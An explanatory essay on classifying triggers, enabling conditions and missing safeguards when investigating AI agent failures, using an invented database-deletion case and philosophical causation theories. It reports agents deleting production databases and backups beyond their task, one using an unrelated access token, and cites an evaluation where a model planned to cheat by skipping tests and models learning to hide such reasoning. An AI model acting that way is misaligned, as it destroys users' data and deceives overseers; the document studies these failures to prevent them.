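# Causes and Enabling Conditions in the Root-Cause Analysis of AI Failures

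## Triggers, enabling conditions and missing safeguards

Root-cause analysis is a family of methods for tracing a failure back to the factors behind it, so that the failure does not happen again. Investigators use it in aviation, nuclear power, medicine, manufacturing and computing, and now on AI systems. This work became more pressing in 2026, when AI laboratories had to account for break-ins that their own agents had carried out.

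An investigation of an AI failure usually finds an event that triggered the harm and several conditions that allowed it, such as an open network path, a missing monitor or a missing approval step. People argue more about the conditions than about the event, partly because several of the conditions are absences, and it is unclear how an absence can cause anything. The classification matters because organisations tend to fix what they call a cause and leave alone what they call background.

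### An invented case

A company runs a coding agent, an AI system that writes commands and executes them on the company's computers. An engineer tells the agent to free disk space. The agent runs a command that deletes the production database (the live one customers use), and the company loses the data. The investigators list five factors and label each with a letter.

- T: the agent issued the deletion command.
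- K: the agent held a credential, a digital key, that opened the production systems. Freeing disk space did not require it.
- G: an approval gate, at which a person must confirm a destructive command before it runs. The company had none.
- M: an alert that goes out when a deletion starts. The monitoring software offered one, but it was off, because nobody had ever turned it on.
- R: a responder, meaning someone on call to act on an alert. Nobody was on call.

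T and K stand for things that were present, while G, M and R stand for things that were missing, so the investigators write "G absent", "M absent" and "R absent". M and R could have made a difference only because the hosting platform takes some minutes to complete a deletion, and a person can cancel it during that time.

Real cases look much the same. According to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, in April 2026. The outage lasted 30 hours. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) describes the counterpart of K: the agent was working in a practice copy of the system, hit a credential that did not match, and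 found an access token in an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too fast for an on-call engineer to read an alert, so M and R would probably not have stopped it, though they might have in the invented case.

### The terms

The *trigger* is the event that started the failure, in this case T. An *enabling condition* is something that allowed the trigger to lead to the failure but did not itself start the failure. K is an enabling condition because the agent may have held the credential for months, and the database was fine every day before the failure.

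A *safeguard* is anything meant to prevent, detect or limit a failure. The gate is meant to prevent failures, the alert to detect them and the responder to limit them. A *missing safeguard* is one that was not in place when the trigger occurred. Investigators should distinguish it from a safeguard that was in place but failed, or that somebody had switched off, bypassed or ignored. M is a borderline case. The alert counts as missing because nobody had ever turned it on. If an engineer had silenced it the week before, it would count as switched off, and the investigators would want to know why.

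Fortune (2025) reported a case in which a safeguard existed but failed. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the software company Replit's coding agent when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, despite a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent any change to live systems. Replit had to make a freeze binding, while the company in the invented case has to build a gate where there was none.

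An *omission* is something that did not happen or was not there, treated as a possible cause. A *contributing factor* is any event or condition that made a difference to the failure, whatever its role. The usual way to check whether a factor made a difference is the *but-for test*, which means asking whether the failure would still have happened without it. The five letters are only candidate contributing factors until someone has run such a test.

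In engineering practice, a *root cause* is an underlying factor whose correction should prevent recurrence, but its definition varies between published standards.

### Two answers to the same question

If asked what destroyed the database, someone at the company will probably say that the agent ran a delete command, and will treat the lack of a gate as a background condition. An engineer writing up the incident will often identify the missing gate as the root cause and the command as only the trigger.

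The same reversal appears in press coverage. The OECD summary of the PocketOS case attributes the loss to the agent, which misinterpreted a routine task. Fortune (2026) covered a similar case, in which the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the site's live environment and a database holding years of course material. Although the tool did the deleting there too, Fortune's reporter named a small setup mistake on a new laptop as the root cause, because it led the tool to treat the live system as duplicates to clean up.

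Some software engineers avoid the clash by recording both. Google's *Example Postmortem*, a sample incident report about a search service for Shakespeare's works, has separate fields for root causes and the trigger. This helps, but engineers still have to decide which factor goes in which field. The sample's root-cause field combines a resource leak with an exceptionally high load, but the load, which came from people searching for a newly discovered sonnet, looks more like an event than a standing weakness.

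Separate fields for triggers and root causes also let engineers count how often each type occurs. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on a sample of thousands of incident reports, reports that releases of new program code triggered 37% of outages, releases of new settings 31% and hardware 2%. A software company cannot stop releasing software, so it cannot tell what to repair from the triggers alone. It has to look at what let a bad release through, and Google's engineers aim their improvements at root-cause types such as faulty interface design and immature planning of changes.

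### Mill's challenge

The bystander who blames the command and the engineer who blames the missing gate both assume that one factor deserves to be called the cause. Mill rejected this assumption in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic* (1843 and later editions).

Mill gives the example of a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People say the dish killed him, though eating it does not generally cause death. He died because of the dish together with his bodily constitution, his state of health that day and perhaps even the state of the atmosphere, and without any one of these he would have lived. Mill concludes that the "real Cause, is the whole of these antecedents", and that, philosophically speaking, nobody has the right to call only one of them the cause.

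Mill explains that the dish looks special because eating it was an event, while the other conditions were states that could have gone on indefinitely without harm. The event came last and completed the set of conditions, so the effect followed at once, and people mistake this closeness in time for a closer causal tie. T is related to K as the dish is to the man's constitution.

People also don't always name the most recent condition as the cause. When a stone thrown into water sinks, it is equally correct to say that it sank because of the earth, because it was within range of the earth's attraction, or because it was heavier than the same volume of water. Mill calls the way people choose among such conditions "capricious". They name whichever condition is most conspicuous, or whichever one they happen to be insisting on.

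People will even name an absence as a cause. In Mill's example, they say an army was surprised "because the sentinel was off his post", which amounts to a missing safeguard. Mill points out that the sentinel's absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. He says people mean only that the surprise would not have happened if the sentinel had been on duty. He counts such negative conditions as part of the whole cause, but thinks they can all be summed up as the absence of preventing causes. That summary is enough for a logician, but the company needs to know which preventing cause to install.

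(Philosophers still disagree about whether an absence can be a cause at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) the stock example is a plant that dies because Anna fails to water it. David Armstrong held that omissions are no part of what really drives events. Others take causes to be facts, and it is a fact that Anna did not water the plant. An investigator can get a long way on Mill's reading, which only requires that the outcome would have been different.)

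In the database case, Mill's view implies that the cause was T, K and the absence of G, M and R, together with many conditions too obvious to write down, such as the database's existence. On this view, the engineer who names the missing gate as the cause and the bystander who names the command are both choosing arbitrarily. Any scheme for classifying the factors therefore needs a basis other than the investigator's preferences.

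Many later philosophers agreed with Mill. David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened otherwise, wrote in 1973 that he had nothing to say about these "principles of invidious discrimination". Yet *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) starts from the observation that people easily pick one cause out of many, such as the lightning bolt rather than the oxygen when they explain a fire.

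Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* replies to Mill and Lewis that people follow regular patterns when they single out one factor as the cause. In experiments, for instance, when an effect requires two factors together, people favour the less normal one, so they choose the lightning over the dry leaves as the cause of a fire. Woodward argues that such habits often serve a goal, which may be to find the best factor to intervene on. He concedes that the habits don't perfectly match such goals, and that people sometimes single out a cause when, given their own goals, they shouldn't.

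This answers about half of the challenge, because a selection that follows a pattern is not capricious. But a selection that serves a goal is still relative to that goal, and Mill himself had said that almost any condition can be called the cause "according to the purpose of our immediate discourse". This supports the fairly modest recommendation that investigators state what a classification is for before making it.

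### Three purposes

Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, discusses an example similar in structure to the database case, taken from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A peasant in India names drought as the cause of a famine. The World Food authority names the government's failure to build up reserves, a missing safeguard, and treats the drought as a mere condition. Hart and Honoré argue that each party picks what is abnormal from its own point of view. The peasant takes the food policy for granted, while the authority compares India with other countries. Lipton objects that the drought and the lack of reserves would both explain the famine even if both were normal. He seems right, and likewise, if no company in the industry had approval gates, the absence of one would still help to explain the lost database. The peasant and the authority more likely disagree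 because they want the answer for different purposes.

An investigator may want to *explain* the failure, including why it happened when it did. Her explanation must include T, because the gate was also absent the day before. If she wants to *prevent recurrence*, she can use Mill's whole set as a list of places to intervene, since removing any necessary member prevents the same failure from happening in the same way. If she wants to *assign responsibility*, she has to know who ought to have acted differently.

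In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Honoré calls cause a "multi-purpose tool" and distinguishes functions similar to these. He connects Mill's whole set of conditions with the forward-looking function of predicting what will happen when certain conditions are present together. Explaining an event and attributing responsibility for it both require selecting among the conditions, but from different points of view. He also shows that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. It is not necessary because an employer may be liable for harm that an employee did, and it is not sufficient because the conduct must also be of a kind that the law treats as unlawful or as a source of liability. Investigating what led to the deletion will therefore not show whose job it was to build the gate.

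Dray, in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, calls the line between explanatory and attributive judgements "remarkably elusive". That may well be true of single sentences, which often explain and blame at the same time. Investigators can still ask separately what explains a failure and who or what is to blame for it, and problems arise when they do not.

If the company applies the single label "root cause" to the agent's command, it can explain why the database was lost that day, but it has little to repair. It can change the model or reword the instruction, but the next agent will hold the same credential and face no gate. If it applies the label to the absent gate instead, it knows what to build but can't explain why the loss happened when it did. And if the staff read "root cause" as "at fault", the platform team takes the blame for a gate that perhaps nobody had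 asked it to build. Teams that expect this will fight over the label, and they have a reason to keep quiet about other conditions they know of.

Grigorev's case shows how different the answers can be. According to Fortune, he wrote that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes from end to end. He was judging his own conduct. The laptop's setup can still help explain the failure, and his judgment doesn't determine what he should change first.

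Another weakness of naming a single "root cause" is that one can always ask what caused it. If the gate was absent because nobody had reviewed the agent's permissions, one can ask why nobody had reviewed them, and so on. Rasmussen observed in *Event analysis and the problem of causality* that finding the causes of an accident after the fact depends on a pragmatic stop-rule, a working convention about where to end the analysis. An engineer tends to stop at something she can fix and a lawyer at someone who had a duty, and each may then call that stopping point the root cause.

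### The record

The way out is to keep the answers in separate columns. The investigators give every factor a row and fill in the row from left to right. For the database the record starts like this:

| Factor | What it was | Made a difference? | Expected to be otherwise? | Role | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | Agent issued the deletion command | | | | | |
| K | Agent held a production credential it did not need | | | | | |
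| G absent | No approval gate for destructive commands | | | | | |
| M absent | Deletion alert off | | | | | |
| R absent | Nobody on call | | | | | |

The question of whether a factor made a difference comes early because, as Woodward argues, selecting among causes only makes sense once one has a set of causally relevant factors. This step excludes any factor that made no difference, however scandalous it looks. Nothing up to this point conflicts with Mill's view, because the record treats all the relevant factors alike.

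The next column records whether a rule, a design or normal practice called for something different. The investigators need it because the list of things that were absent has no natural limit. Someone watching the agent's screen that day could have stopped the command, for example, but few people would list the lack of a watcher as a finding. Whether a fact departs from the norm also depends on the setting. In an example Lipton recounts from Hart and Honoré, oxygen is only a condition of a house fire, but it may explain a fire in a laboratory designed to be oxygen-free. Similarly, an agent with production access might be normal at one company and a breach of policy at another.

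The role is trigger, enabling condition or missing safeguard. The label is the term that the chosen investigation standard prescribes for that kind of factor. It has its own column because two investigators working under different standards can agree that the gate was a missing safeguard and still disagree about calling it a root cause. The weight is how much the factor mattered compared with the others. A company that wants to prevent a recurrence will care most about the weight and about which factors made a difference. Someone assigning responsibility will start from what people had reason to expect, and will then have to look outside the record to find who had the duty to provide it.

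## Stating the failure and charting what led to it

Before the investigators can fill in the rest of the record, they have to state exactly what they want to explain. People who ask why the agent destroyed the database may want to know quite different things. Suppose the engineer gave the instruction at 14:02, the agent issued the deletion command at 14:05, and the hosting platform finished the deletion at 14:12.

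- *Why did the agent delete the database rather than leave it alone?* The answer includes the command (T), the credential that gave the command its effect (K) and the absence of the gate (G), where a person could have refused. The alert (M) and the responder (R) don't come into it, because they could only have helped once the deletion was under way.
- *Why did this happen on this run rather than an earlier one?* The agent held the same credential on the earlier runs, and the gate, the alert and the responder were missing then too, so none of these can be the answer. The investigators have to look at T and at whatever changed shortly before it, such as the wording of the instruction or the version of the model.
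- *Why did nobody stop the deletion in time?* Anyone who asks this takes T and K for granted. The answer is that M and R were absent, and G as well if "in time" includes the moment before the command ran.

The *contrast* is the alternative we compare the failure with when we ask why it happened. Here the contrasts are an untouched database, an uneventful earlier run and a cancelled deletion. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argued in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) that causal claims have contrasts on both sides, so that one thing rather than another causes one outcome rather than another. The contrast on the cause side matters for K. The agent could not have deleted anything with a read-only credential, but the outcome would have been the same with an equally powerful credential that expired later. So "the credential caused the loss" is true or false depending on which other credential we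 compare it with.

A manager who asks only "why on this run?" can get a complete and honest answer that mentions no missing safeguard. For the written record, the investigators therefore ask more broadly why the deletion ran to completion instead of stopping partway or never starting. All five factors could be part of the answer.

Even this question leaves out backups. A backup would not have prevented the deletion, but it would have let the company recover its data. In the PocketOS case, the agent deleted the backups along with the database, and anyone asking why the outage lasted 30 hours rather than one should probably start there. The investigators in the invented case should state that their record covers only the deletion, and open a second record on why the company could not restore the data.

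### What to take as given

Every question about causes also has a background that the person asking does not want explained. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, calls this background the *causal field* and illustrates it with the question of what causes influenza. If the question is about human beings in general, the answer has to distinguish people who catch the disease from those who do not, and the virus is an obvious part of that answer. But someone may instead be asking why only some people fall ill where the virus is present. The field is then people in those places, and the virus can't be the answer because it doesn't distinguish those who fall ill from those who do not.

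The question "Why on this run?" is like the narrower influenza question. Its field is this agent's runs at this company, all of which had a production credential and no gate.

Investigators can lose a finding this way without noticing. If they take it as given that the company's agents run without approval gates, no later test will recover G, because they no longer treat it as something that could have been different. A reasonable rule is to give a row to anything somebody might want to change, and to put into the field only what nobody would, such as the existence of the database or the platform's obedience to valid commands. The investigators should also write the field down so that readers can object to it.

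Official definitions can narrow the question too. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two US security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents that arise while companies train or evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) An agent that obeys text planted by an attacker counts as instructed. If such text had led the coding agent to delete the database, the deletion would not primarily be a control incident. The company might well treat it as a cyberattack and ask how the attacker got in, even though the gate would still have been missing.

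### How to enter an absent safeguard

A transcript doesn't show a gate that nobody built, so the investigators have to word the entry for it themselves. "Lack of oversight" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what to imagine adding. A gate, a supervisor, a weekly review or a better alert would all count as oversight, but they would have had different effects.

An entry is testable if it names the safeguard, what it would have done, when the company needed it and its actual state. Even a short entry such as "No approval gate on delete commands at 14:05" is testable, because an investigator can check it against the settings and then ask what a gate would have changed at that point. Including the time rules out a gate installed at 15:00, and including the state distinguishes a missing safeguard from one that was switched off.

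Schaffer's account also helps, because it treats a statement about an absence as describing what actually happened in contrast to something that could have happened instead. "The gate was absent" then means something like "the command ran at once rather than waiting for a person to confirm it".

With these rules the investigators rewrite the column that says what each factor was:

| Factor | What it was |
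|---|---|
| T | At 14:05 the agent issued a command to delete the production database |
| K | At 14:05 the agent held a credential that allowed deletion on the production systems; freeing disk space did not require it |
| G absent | Approval gate, to hold delete commands until a person confirmed them; needed at 14:05; never built |
| M absent | Deletion alert, to notify whoever was on call; needed at 14:05; available in the monitoring software but never turned on |
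| R absent | On-call responder, to read the alert and cancel the deletion; needed from 14:05 to 14:12; nobody on call |

### Charting the events

An *events-and-causal-factors chart* is a timeline with conditions attached. Investigators usually draw events as rectangles, ordered from left to right, and draw each condition as an oval linked to the event it affected. They use dashed outlines for anything they have only inferred.

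The database chart has four rectangles: the engineer asks the agent to free disk space (14:02), the agent issues the deletion command (14:05), the platform starts deleting (14:05) and the platform finishes (14:12). K belongs with the start of the deletion because the platform executed the command on the basis of the credential. The investigators place a missing safeguard where it would have acted, since an absence has no place of its own in the sequence. G therefore goes between the command and the start of the deletion, and M and R go between the start and the finish.

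Drawing the chart shows investigators what they don't know yet. The agent did something between 14:02 and 14:05 that led from a request for disk space to a deletion command, and that part of the chart stays empty until someone reads the transcript.

The chart's weakness is that its arrows show only order. An event can come before the failure without contributing to it, and a condition can look like a cause just because someone added an oval for it. *Why-Because Analysis*, which Peter Ladkin and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces the timeline with a graph in which every arrow represents a causal claim. The investigators put the failure at the top and ask why it happened. They write the answers underneath as nodes, ask the same question of each node, and run two checks as they go.

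In the counterfactual check, the investigators apply the but-for test to each link and remove superfluous causes. They then check sufficiency by considering whether all the causes listed under an effect, taken together, made it certain. If not, the list is incomplete, and they look for what they have left out.

For the database, the top node is "the deletion finished at 14:12". Under it are two nodes, "the deletion started at 14:05" and "nobody cancelled it before 14:12". T, K and the absence of G go under the first, and the absences of M and R go under the second.

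Suppose an investigator listed only T and K as causes of the start. These don't guarantee the start, because a person at a gate could still refuse a command that an agent issued with a valid credential. To complete the list, she has to add that there was no gate. Because the events that did happen are not enough to guarantee the effect, missing safeguards get into a Why-Because graph without anyone having to look for "lack of oversight."

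The links for M and R each fail the counterfactual check when investigators test them separately, even though the company plainly had no way of responding. If the alert had been on but nobody had been on call, nobody would have cancelled the deletion. If a responder had been on call but the alert had been off, the responder would not have known about the deletion. For now, investigators can combine the two into one node, "no working alert and response", which passes the check. The next step addresses how to test factors that depend on each other in this way.

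Mackie's analysis of a house fire has the same structure as the graph. Experts conclude that a short circuit caused the fire. They know it wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove would also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, since the house would not have caught fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been an efficient sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie calls such a factor an INUS condition, meaning an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of a condition that is itself *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if, for some X and some Y, "AX or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself.

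For the start of the deletion, A could be the absent gate and X could be T and K together, with the field as background. Y covers every other way a deletion could have started, such as an engineer's typing error. A could equally be the command, with the absent gate moved into X. Like Mill's account, the formula treats the absent gate and the command alike, so investigators can't use it to tell which is the trigger.

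On Mackie's account, saying that A caused P usually also implies that nothing in Y was present. The investigators should therefore check the platform's log for anything else that would have deleted the database. If a scheduled clean-up job was due to delete it at 14:05, the agent's command made less difference than it seems.

The sufficiency check may fail one level down, under T. The engineer's instruction did not make the deletion command certain, and adding the model, the prompt and the settings may not either, because a language model can produce different output from the same input. Ladkin's method calls for a complete set of causes, but for an agent's choice of command, investigators may have to mark the set as incomplete and, if they can find out, report how often the agent chooses that command under the same conditions.

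### Evidence from AI systems

Each node needs evidence, and for an AI agent much of it lies in records that an ordinary computer failure would not leave. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a list of possible causes together with the records needed to test them. They borrow from the study of human error in fields such as aviation and sort causes into three categories:

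- *System factors* stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the scaffolding (the program code that connects the model to its tools).
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular deployment: the task, the tools and the information available to the agent.
- *Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. They lie closest to the incident but arise from system and contextual factors.

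In the database case, T probably reflects a cognitive error, perhaps a reading of "free disk space" as permission to delete anything large. K is contextual, since Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the problems with tools. G, the missing gate, is a system factor if the gate belonged in the scaffolding, but a contextual one if it belonged on the hosting platform. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise analysts to choose the category that best helps them find a fix. That is good advice for preventing a recurrence, but investigators should not mistake a category chosen for that purpose for the factor's role in the failure.

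M and R don't fit well under the task, the tools or the agent's information, because they concern what people at the company could have done after the agent had acted. An empty on-call rota, for instance, doesn't obviously belong under any of the three headings. A team that looked for causes only under these headings could miss both M and R.

Ezell and colleagues ask for activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. For T, this means the transcript, with every prompt, output and command. For K, it means the agent's permissions as they stood at 14:05, because somebody may have tightened them later that afternoon. Those permissions can be hard to establish. Amazon Web Services (2026) warned in slides for a NIST workshop that AI systems create access keys and service accounts that never appear in the inventories incident responders rely on.

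An investigator also needs to record changes to the system prompt, since someone who records only the model version could miss the cause of a failure. Ezell and colleagues recount how xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations in May 2025, after a change to its system prompt. Even a full list of changes may not be enough to identify the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, OpenAI suspected that several changes that had looked beneficial individually had together caused the problem.

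Transcripts often include the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a task before acting. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI evaluation in which this text showed a plan to cheat by skipping tests, and a finding that models can learn to hide such behaviour if training penalises them for reasoning about it openly. A transcript is therefore good evidence of which command the agent issued, but weaker evidence of why.

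The software around the model can also cause failures. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 agent software projects. They traced 28.0% to mismatches in data formats and 21.9% to drift in the outside software that the projects depended on, which is a reason to record the versions of that software too. They also found that weak error handling and limited logging often obscured the underlying cause. They excluded reports that nobody could reproduce, so the percentages may not hold for the failures that are hardest to investigate.

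Even when logs exist, they may be scattered. The trade site ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure among the obstacles NIST identified. In the database case, the transcript, the platform's log and the monitoring settings could be in three systems, each with its own clock. The investigators should compare the clocks before they trust a chart that places two events at 14:05.

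### Reproducing the run

With ordinary software, an investigator can often reproduce a failure by feeding in the same input. According to ExecutiveGov, a NIST report on a workshop it held in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, explains that AI incidents are harder to reproduce because AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions. The report stresses the value of detailed records of deployed models, data sources, agents, infrastructure, identities and outside dependencies.

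Several speakers at the workshop had made the same point more sharply. In the abstracts in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that forensic work on agents fails without a "reproducibility envelope" captured before the incident. Presumably this would contain what is needed to rerun the agent: the model version, prompts, settings, permissions and tool responses. James Perry of CrowdStrike describes AI infrastructure as ephemeral and often unlogged. Both work for companies that sell security services, but Shah and colleagues' finding about poor logging is consistent with their claims.

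A company may not be able to assemble all this alone. The October guidance from NIST and the security agencies calls for preserving model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and the surrounding environment as far as an investigation needs them, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A company that rents its model from a provider has no weights to preserve. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to provide evidence.

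MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool-use records and protecting the sensitive information in them. A transcript of the database deletion, for example, could well contain customers' data. NIST plans to examine how logging practices should change but has set no deadlines for new guidance.

Suppose the company can rebuild the conditions in an isolated copy of its systems. It gives the agent the same instruction 50 times, and the agent issues the deletion command in 4 of them. The investigators still can't say why it did so on this run. But they have learnt that the command was not a freak event, since at a rate of 8% a company that gives this instruction once a week should expect it about every three months. (With only 50 runs, the true rate could easily be half or double that.)

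If they can't rebuild the conditions, they lose much of what they could have learnt about T, but far less about the other rows. From permissions, settings and the on-call rota, they can establish that the agent held the credential and that the company had no gate, no working alert and nobody on call at 14:05, even if the agent never issues that command again.

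## Testing whether a missing safeguard made a difference

In the next column of the record, the investigators write whether each factor made a difference, usually using the but-for test, which courts also use. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) traces most of the recent definitions of what caused a particular event to Lewis's 1973 work, which rests on the same idea.

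Lewis also proposed a way to judge what would have happened without a given factor. One considers the possible courses of events that lack the factor but otherwise differ least from what happened. If the outcome doesn't occur in those, it depended on the factor. When the factor is the absence of a safeguard, this means adding the safeguard and changing as little else as possible. To test G, the investigators imagine an ordinary approval gate at 14:05, with the same agent, instruction and credential. They shouldn't imagine a more careful company that had also restricted the credential and filled the on-call rota, because then they couldn't tell which improvement saved the database.

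### What a monitor would have had to do

A gate holds a command automatically, while a monitor only raises an alert that someone must act on. The claim that a monitor would have prevented a failure therefore needs separate evidence for three things: that the monitor would have raised an alert, that someone would have responded in time, and that the response would have prevented the failure.

- *The monitor would have detected the event.* The investigators can run it on the logs and see whether it reacts to the deletion.
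- *Someone would have acted on the alert.* The evidence is the on-call rota and what the staff did with earlier alerts. If they had muted the last thirty, a thirty-first would probably not have helped.
- *The action would have come in time.* In the invented case the deletion ran from 14:05 to 14:12. If the alert takes one minute to arrive and the responder needs four to understand it and cancel the deletion, she finishes at 14:10, with two minutes to spare. In the PocketOS case she would have had nine seconds.

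People who write that "monitoring would have caught this" often have evidence only that monitoring was missing. This can also be true when a company such as OpenAI makes such a claim about its own incident.

### The database case as a formula

It helps to write down exactly how the five factors combine. Let each letter stand for the thing being present, so that G means the company had a working gate and R means somebody was on call. Then:

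failure = T AND K AND (NOT G) AND NOT (M AND R)

In words, the company loses the database if the agent issues the command, the credential gives access to the production systems, no gate holds the command, and the company lacks the alert, the responder, or both, which it would need to cancel the deletion. For now, the formula assumes that every safeguard works perfectly.

On the day of the failure, T and K were true and G, M and R were false. The but-for test amounts to flipping one of these values at a time and re-evaluating the formula.

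| What the investigators change | T | K | G | M | R | Database lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| No deletion command | **no** | yes | no | no | no | no |
| No production credential | yes | **no** | no | no | no | no |
| Gate in place | yes | yes | **yes** | no | no | no |
| Alert on | yes | yes | no | **yes** | no | yes |
| Responder on call | yes | yes | no | no | **yes** | yes |
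| Alert on and responder on call | yes | yes | no | **yes** | **yes** | no |

T, K and the missing gate each pass. The missing alert and the missing responder each fail, because neither safeguard helps without the other.

If the investigators stop there, they have to remove both M and R from the record. The monitoring team can correctly say that its alert alone would have made no difference, and whoever draws up the rota can say the same about the responder. But the last row of the table shows that the company would have kept its database if it had had both, so the two teams can't both be excused.

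The trouble comes from the last part of the formula, NOT (M AND R), which is logically the same as (NOT M) OR (NOT R). Either absence was enough to leave the deletion running, so correcting only one would not have stopped it. If the company switched on the alert the next day and changed nothing else, including the rota, the missing responder would then pass the but-for test.

Investigators can treat the two absences as a single factor, "no working alert and response", as in the Why-Because graph. This gives the right answer here only because someone chose the right group. A group that also included the office lights being out would pass the same test, since reversing all three conditions would have saved the database. The investigators need a rule that includes the alert and the responder but excludes the lights.

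### Mackie's repair

Mackie's INUS condition supplies one. The idea is to list every minimal set of conditions that would have been enough for the failure, where "minimal" means that no member is superfluous. For the database there are two:

1. T, K, no gate, no alert
2. T, K, no gate, no responder

In Mackie's formula "AX or Y", let A be the missing alert, X the first three items of the first set, and Y the whole of the second set. The missing alert isn't sufficient by itself. X isn't sufficient either, because a company with both an alert and a responder would have cancelled the deletion. So the missing alert is an INUS condition, and by the same reasoning so is the missing responder. The office lights appear in neither set. T, K and the missing gate appear in both, so they also pass the but-for test.

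Being an INUS condition isn't enough to make something a cause, though, because Mackie usually also requires that Y was absent. Here Y was present in full, so the missing alert doesn't meet that requirement. Mackie discusses similar cases, including a barn in which lightning and a tramp's cigarette set light to the straw at the same moment, and a man hit in the heart by two bullets from a firing squad simultaneously. He thinks that people hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, that the ordinary concept of cause doesn't deal clearly with such cases, and that we are free to add a rule under which each event counts as a cause.

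The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed such a rule, known as the NESS test. A factor passes if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, even if another sufficient set was also present. The missing alert and the missing responder both pass. This seems the right convention for an investigator, since the alternative is to record that neither omission was part of the company's failure to respond.

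In another of Mackie's examples, which is relevant to M and R, a cricket team's wicket-keeper is injured, so he can't bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either mishap alone was enough to lose the match, so neither passes the but-for test. But the injury caused both, and without it the team would have won. Investigators who find two absences that mask each other should look for a common cause like this. If the company had neither an alert nor a rota because it had decided in the spring not to set up an operations team, that decision passes the plain but-for test and should be given a row.

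### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Mackie's method needs a list of sufficient sets, which gets long when there are many factors. Halpern and fellow computer scientist Judea Pearl instead describe a situation with variables and with equations, like the one above, that specify how some variables depend on others. They define *actual cause*, the cause of a particular event, in terms of changes to those variables. They published a definition in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in 2015.

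Under the 2005 definition, a factor is a cause of the failure if it meets three requirements.

1. The factor and the failure both actually occurred.
2. (a) One can set some of the other variables to chosen values, which need not be the actual ones, so that changing the factor would then prevent the failure. (b) With the factor left as it was, the failure still occurs under those settings. It also occurs if one applies only some of the settings, or holds any of the remaining variables at their actual values.
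3. The factor contains nothing superfluous.

For the missing alert, the investigators choose the setting "responder on call". Under that setting, switching the alert on saves the database, so the missing alert meets 2(a). With the alert off, the company loses the database whether or not somebody is on call, so the missing alert also meets 2(b). A single variable cannot be reduced any further, so the missing alert is a cause. The same argument with the alert and the responder swapped shows that the missing responder is also a cause.

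Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition differs from their 2001 definition in the words "only some of the settings" in 2(b). Suppose a second agent also held a production credential but issued no command that day. The 2001 definition counts its credential as a cause of the loss, because it allows a scenario in which the second agent issued the command and the first did not. The 2005 definition also tests what happens when only part of that scenario applies. If the first agent's command is removed and the second agent remains idle, nobody deletes anything, so the second agent's credential fails 2(b) and does not count as a cause.

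The NESS test gives the same result for the alert and the responder. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of that test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

In the 2015 version, Halpern keeps the first and third requirements and simplifies the second. An investigator may now hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. She can no longer imagine a responder who was not there, so she cannot show that the alert alone made a difference. But she may change both variables at once, which saves the database, and both changes are needed because neither would save it alone. So the cause is the pair "alert off and nobody on call", and Halpern calls each member *part of a cause*. The third requirement excludes the office lights.

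The results for T, K and the missing gate are the same whichever definition we use. Halpern proves that anything that passes the plain but-for test is a cause under all three definitions, and that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the other two.

For the record the 2015 version is more useful, because "part of a cause" preserves the fact that neither repair would have worked without the other. A manager who reads that the missing alert was "a cause" may switch on the alert and consider the matter closed. The column can then read as follows:

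| Factor | Made a difference? |
|---|---|
| T | Yes |
| K | Yes |
| G absent | Yes, if a person at the gate would have refused |
| M absent | Only together with R absent |
| R absent | Only together with M absent |

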